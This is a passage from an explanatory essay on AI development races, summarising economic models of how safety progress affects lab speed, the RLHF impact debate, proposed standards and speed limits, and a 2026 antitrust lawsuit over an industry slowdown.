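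Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can then wipe out the whole benefit of a breakthrough. Whether it does depends on how close firms already are to the highest performance they can practically reach. Reckless firms are already at that limit, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Moderately careful firms still have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to help. The limit works like the speed cap in the small model.

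In the safety-performance model, a breakthrough can raise the total risk only if it improves safety at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice. It also warns that safety work might help researchers raise the performance limit, which would bring back some of the compensation.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much of a safety gain developers might offset by moving faster. In the paper, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating programming work to surpassing the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

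Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept to the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of their computing power used to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. This offsets about a quarter of the safety gain. For larger improvements, the offset is between 26% and 34%. The labs in this model do compensate for safer technology, but far from completely, much as Sobel and Nesbit found in NASCAR.

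The labs race because each one demands a very large safety benefit before it will accept a delay. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize worth a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning it, the smallest cut in cumulative hazard that justifies one more month is:

```
racing lab:        N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π
                   3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5  ≈  8.3%
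labs acting as one:                         r  =  0.25%
```

A racing lab therefore requires a benefit 33 times as large as the three labs would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a lab can take it from another by hurrying, but hurrying doesn't make it larger for the industry as a whole. Gan chose κ so that the labs would put half their computing power into research, so the 8.3% partly reflects that assumption. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the benefit a racing lab requires is only about seven times what the labs would require together.

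More competitors make the problem worse in several of these models. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Assurance could add to the danger in this way if it became cheap enough to bring new firms into the race, though the paper doesn't study that case.

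### When safety progress encourages restraint

Faster safety progress can also make firms more willing to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is above it. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold.

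Pacing costs less when the threshold rises quickly. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, that safety advances at a fraction g of racing speed, and that the yearly chance of disaster above the threshold is constant. Starting level with the threshold, both firms then do better by pacing together than by racing forever if:

```
yearly chance of disaster > (1 − g) × 10%
```

If safety under pacing advances at half its racing speed, pacing is better only when the chance of disaster exceeds 5% a year. At four fifths of racing speed, the threshold falls to 2%. Assurance that raises this fraction, g, therefore makes restraint more attractive.

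But it doesn't guarantee restraint. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and at intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist: both firms racing or both firms pacing themselves. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can continue even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

They reach a more hopeful conclusion than Gan partly because their firms react to each other as the race goes on. Gan's labs each choose a fixed share of computing for research at the start, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for rushing. Real developers can react, but they often don't know what their rivals are building.

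*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Volunteers played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

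Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. If developers behave similarly, they may respond less to the quality of their safety tools, and more to their rivals, than the speed-choice model assumes. But the analysis of rivals' moves was exploratory, and the volunteers risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster caused by a developer would also harm other people.

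### Does safety work remove a brake?

Supporters of commercially useful assurance expect it to change who wins the race. In a simple example, two developers can each check their models carefully or skip the checks. These invented payoffs are for one developer, and its rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 4 | 1 |
| Skips checks | 5 | 2 |

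Skipping the checks gives a developer one point more than being careful, whatever its rival does, so both developers skip them and get 2, although both would get 4 if they were careful. Now suppose better assurance spares a careful developer so much rework that its payoff rises by 2. A careful developer then gets 6 if its rival is also careful and 3 if its rival skips the checks, which is one point more than it would get by skipping them in either case. Each developer therefore chooses to be careful without needing a promise from the other.

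In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield expected developers to cooperate on safety more readily if they trusted one another, lost less when a rival stopped cooperating and gained less by doing so themselves. Assurance that saves time helps reduce both that loss and that gain. But Askell and her co-authors also wanted joint research, more outside oversight and incentives to meet high standards, because they didn't expect the market to provide enough safety by itself.

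Critics reply that the table leaves out what the developers are building. If both are careful and move faster, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control them. On this view, unreliability slows AI because customers won't trust unreliable models with important work. Assurance that fixes ordinary faults removes that constraint without solving the harder problems of more capable systems.

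*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) offers a way to describe that worry. It treats the effort that safety requires as varying with a technology's capability, so that it can be low at one level and very high at the next. Suppose a developer needs four months of safety work at each of three capability levels and three years at the fourth. A tool that halves the work at the first three levels brings the developer to the fourth six months earlier but doesn't shorten the three years of work needed there. This does no harm if the developer then waits, but if competition makes the developer go ahead, everyone has had six months less to prepare. A tool that shortened the work at the fourth level would be far more valuable, even if it did nothing for current products.

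The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train InstructGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended his 2017–2020 work on it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people evaluating what a model does, so researchers needed to get that working before they could study how it fails. He also wrote that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and he did not claim that all RLHF research is good.

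Christiano also thought that RLHF had little effect on the pace of AI, because developers could make models useful in other ways. In his view, holding RLHF back would mostly have hidden what models could already do, so people would have underestimated AI for longer and faced a more sudden change when they found out.

A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic's best guess was that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Another commenter doubted that RLHF's development depended on alignment researchers, since the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have built something equally good without them.

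The $10 billion figure is one person's guess, and nobody can test what would have happened without RLHF. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If another team would have produced a similar chatbot a year later, alignment researchers sped up the race by at most a year. Whether that mattered depends on what people would have done with the extra year.

Gan uses a model to make the same point about delay in general. An extra month of delay leaves the world exposed to existing models for longer, but it reduces the total danger if safety researchers learn enough in that time, because their knowledge protects every later model. When Gan sets safety learning to zero, delay only adds to the risk, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Slowing capabilities is therefore useful only if safety research continues in the meantime. Some of that research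 needs access to capable models, so the limits on capabilities can't be too strict either.

### Standards, slowing and limits

Shared standards are the mildest remedy. On 29 September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

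Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, but it could still reduce the risk. If every lab in the model raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs also put more into capability research. If the labs also share a limit on speed, the same safety effort lowers the risk to about 4%.

The ideal limit in Gan's model is extreme. It almost stops capability research and stretches the period from 18 months to 69. A milder rule that delays the end of the period by at most 12 months reduces the risk from 75% to 47%. If only one lab slows to the ideal pace, the other two slow down a little and the risk is still 57%. This supports the developers' complaint that they can't achieve much alone, though it doesn't excuse them from acting.

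Other proposals apply only once models become dangerous enough. IFP, a US think tank, suggests setting thresholds for AI that automates AI research. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the risky research to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing and for legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. A power over deployment wouldn't stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, so it wouldn't slow that part of the race.

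Limits also have drawbacks. If regulators set them too low, people lose useful products for little gain in safety, and developers in other countries may ignore them. Critics of calls to slow down have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading firms, which would stay ahead if a rule froze everyone's progress.

Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to detect cheating. Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if all his competitors paused too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that if a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, even when both firms would rather stop. It also finds that if each firm doubts its rival would ever stop, they always race until disaster.

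Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire at moderate levels of trust because each firm may wait to see its rival stop first. Outside audits could provide some of the missing information if they covered unreleased models. Assurance would then be evidence that rivals are keeping a promise, as well as that a product works.

### The antitrust dispute

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that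 would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to go more slowly than competition would make them. They don't object if a company slows down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer also argues on safety grounds that private deals between powerful companies are a poor way to control a dangerous technology.

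American courts have been unsympathetic to similar defences. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. But the engineers had written their ban into a code of ethics, whereas the AI companies' leaders had made public statements on the same day. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement rather than several people supporting the same idea.

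The effect on subscribers is less clear than the lawsuit suggests. Gan points out that a common limit on research would free up computing power for customers, who might get more use out of today's models but wait longer for better ones. His model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his essay, where he asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to enable their talks with a narrow antitrust waiver. Justice Department guidance already allows some joint research and standard-setting to be judged by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks it makes sense to distinguish safety standards and limits on research speed from agreements about prices or output, but his model doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. Even the White House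 accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Unlike a voluntary pact, it would also bind developers that never agreed to slow down.
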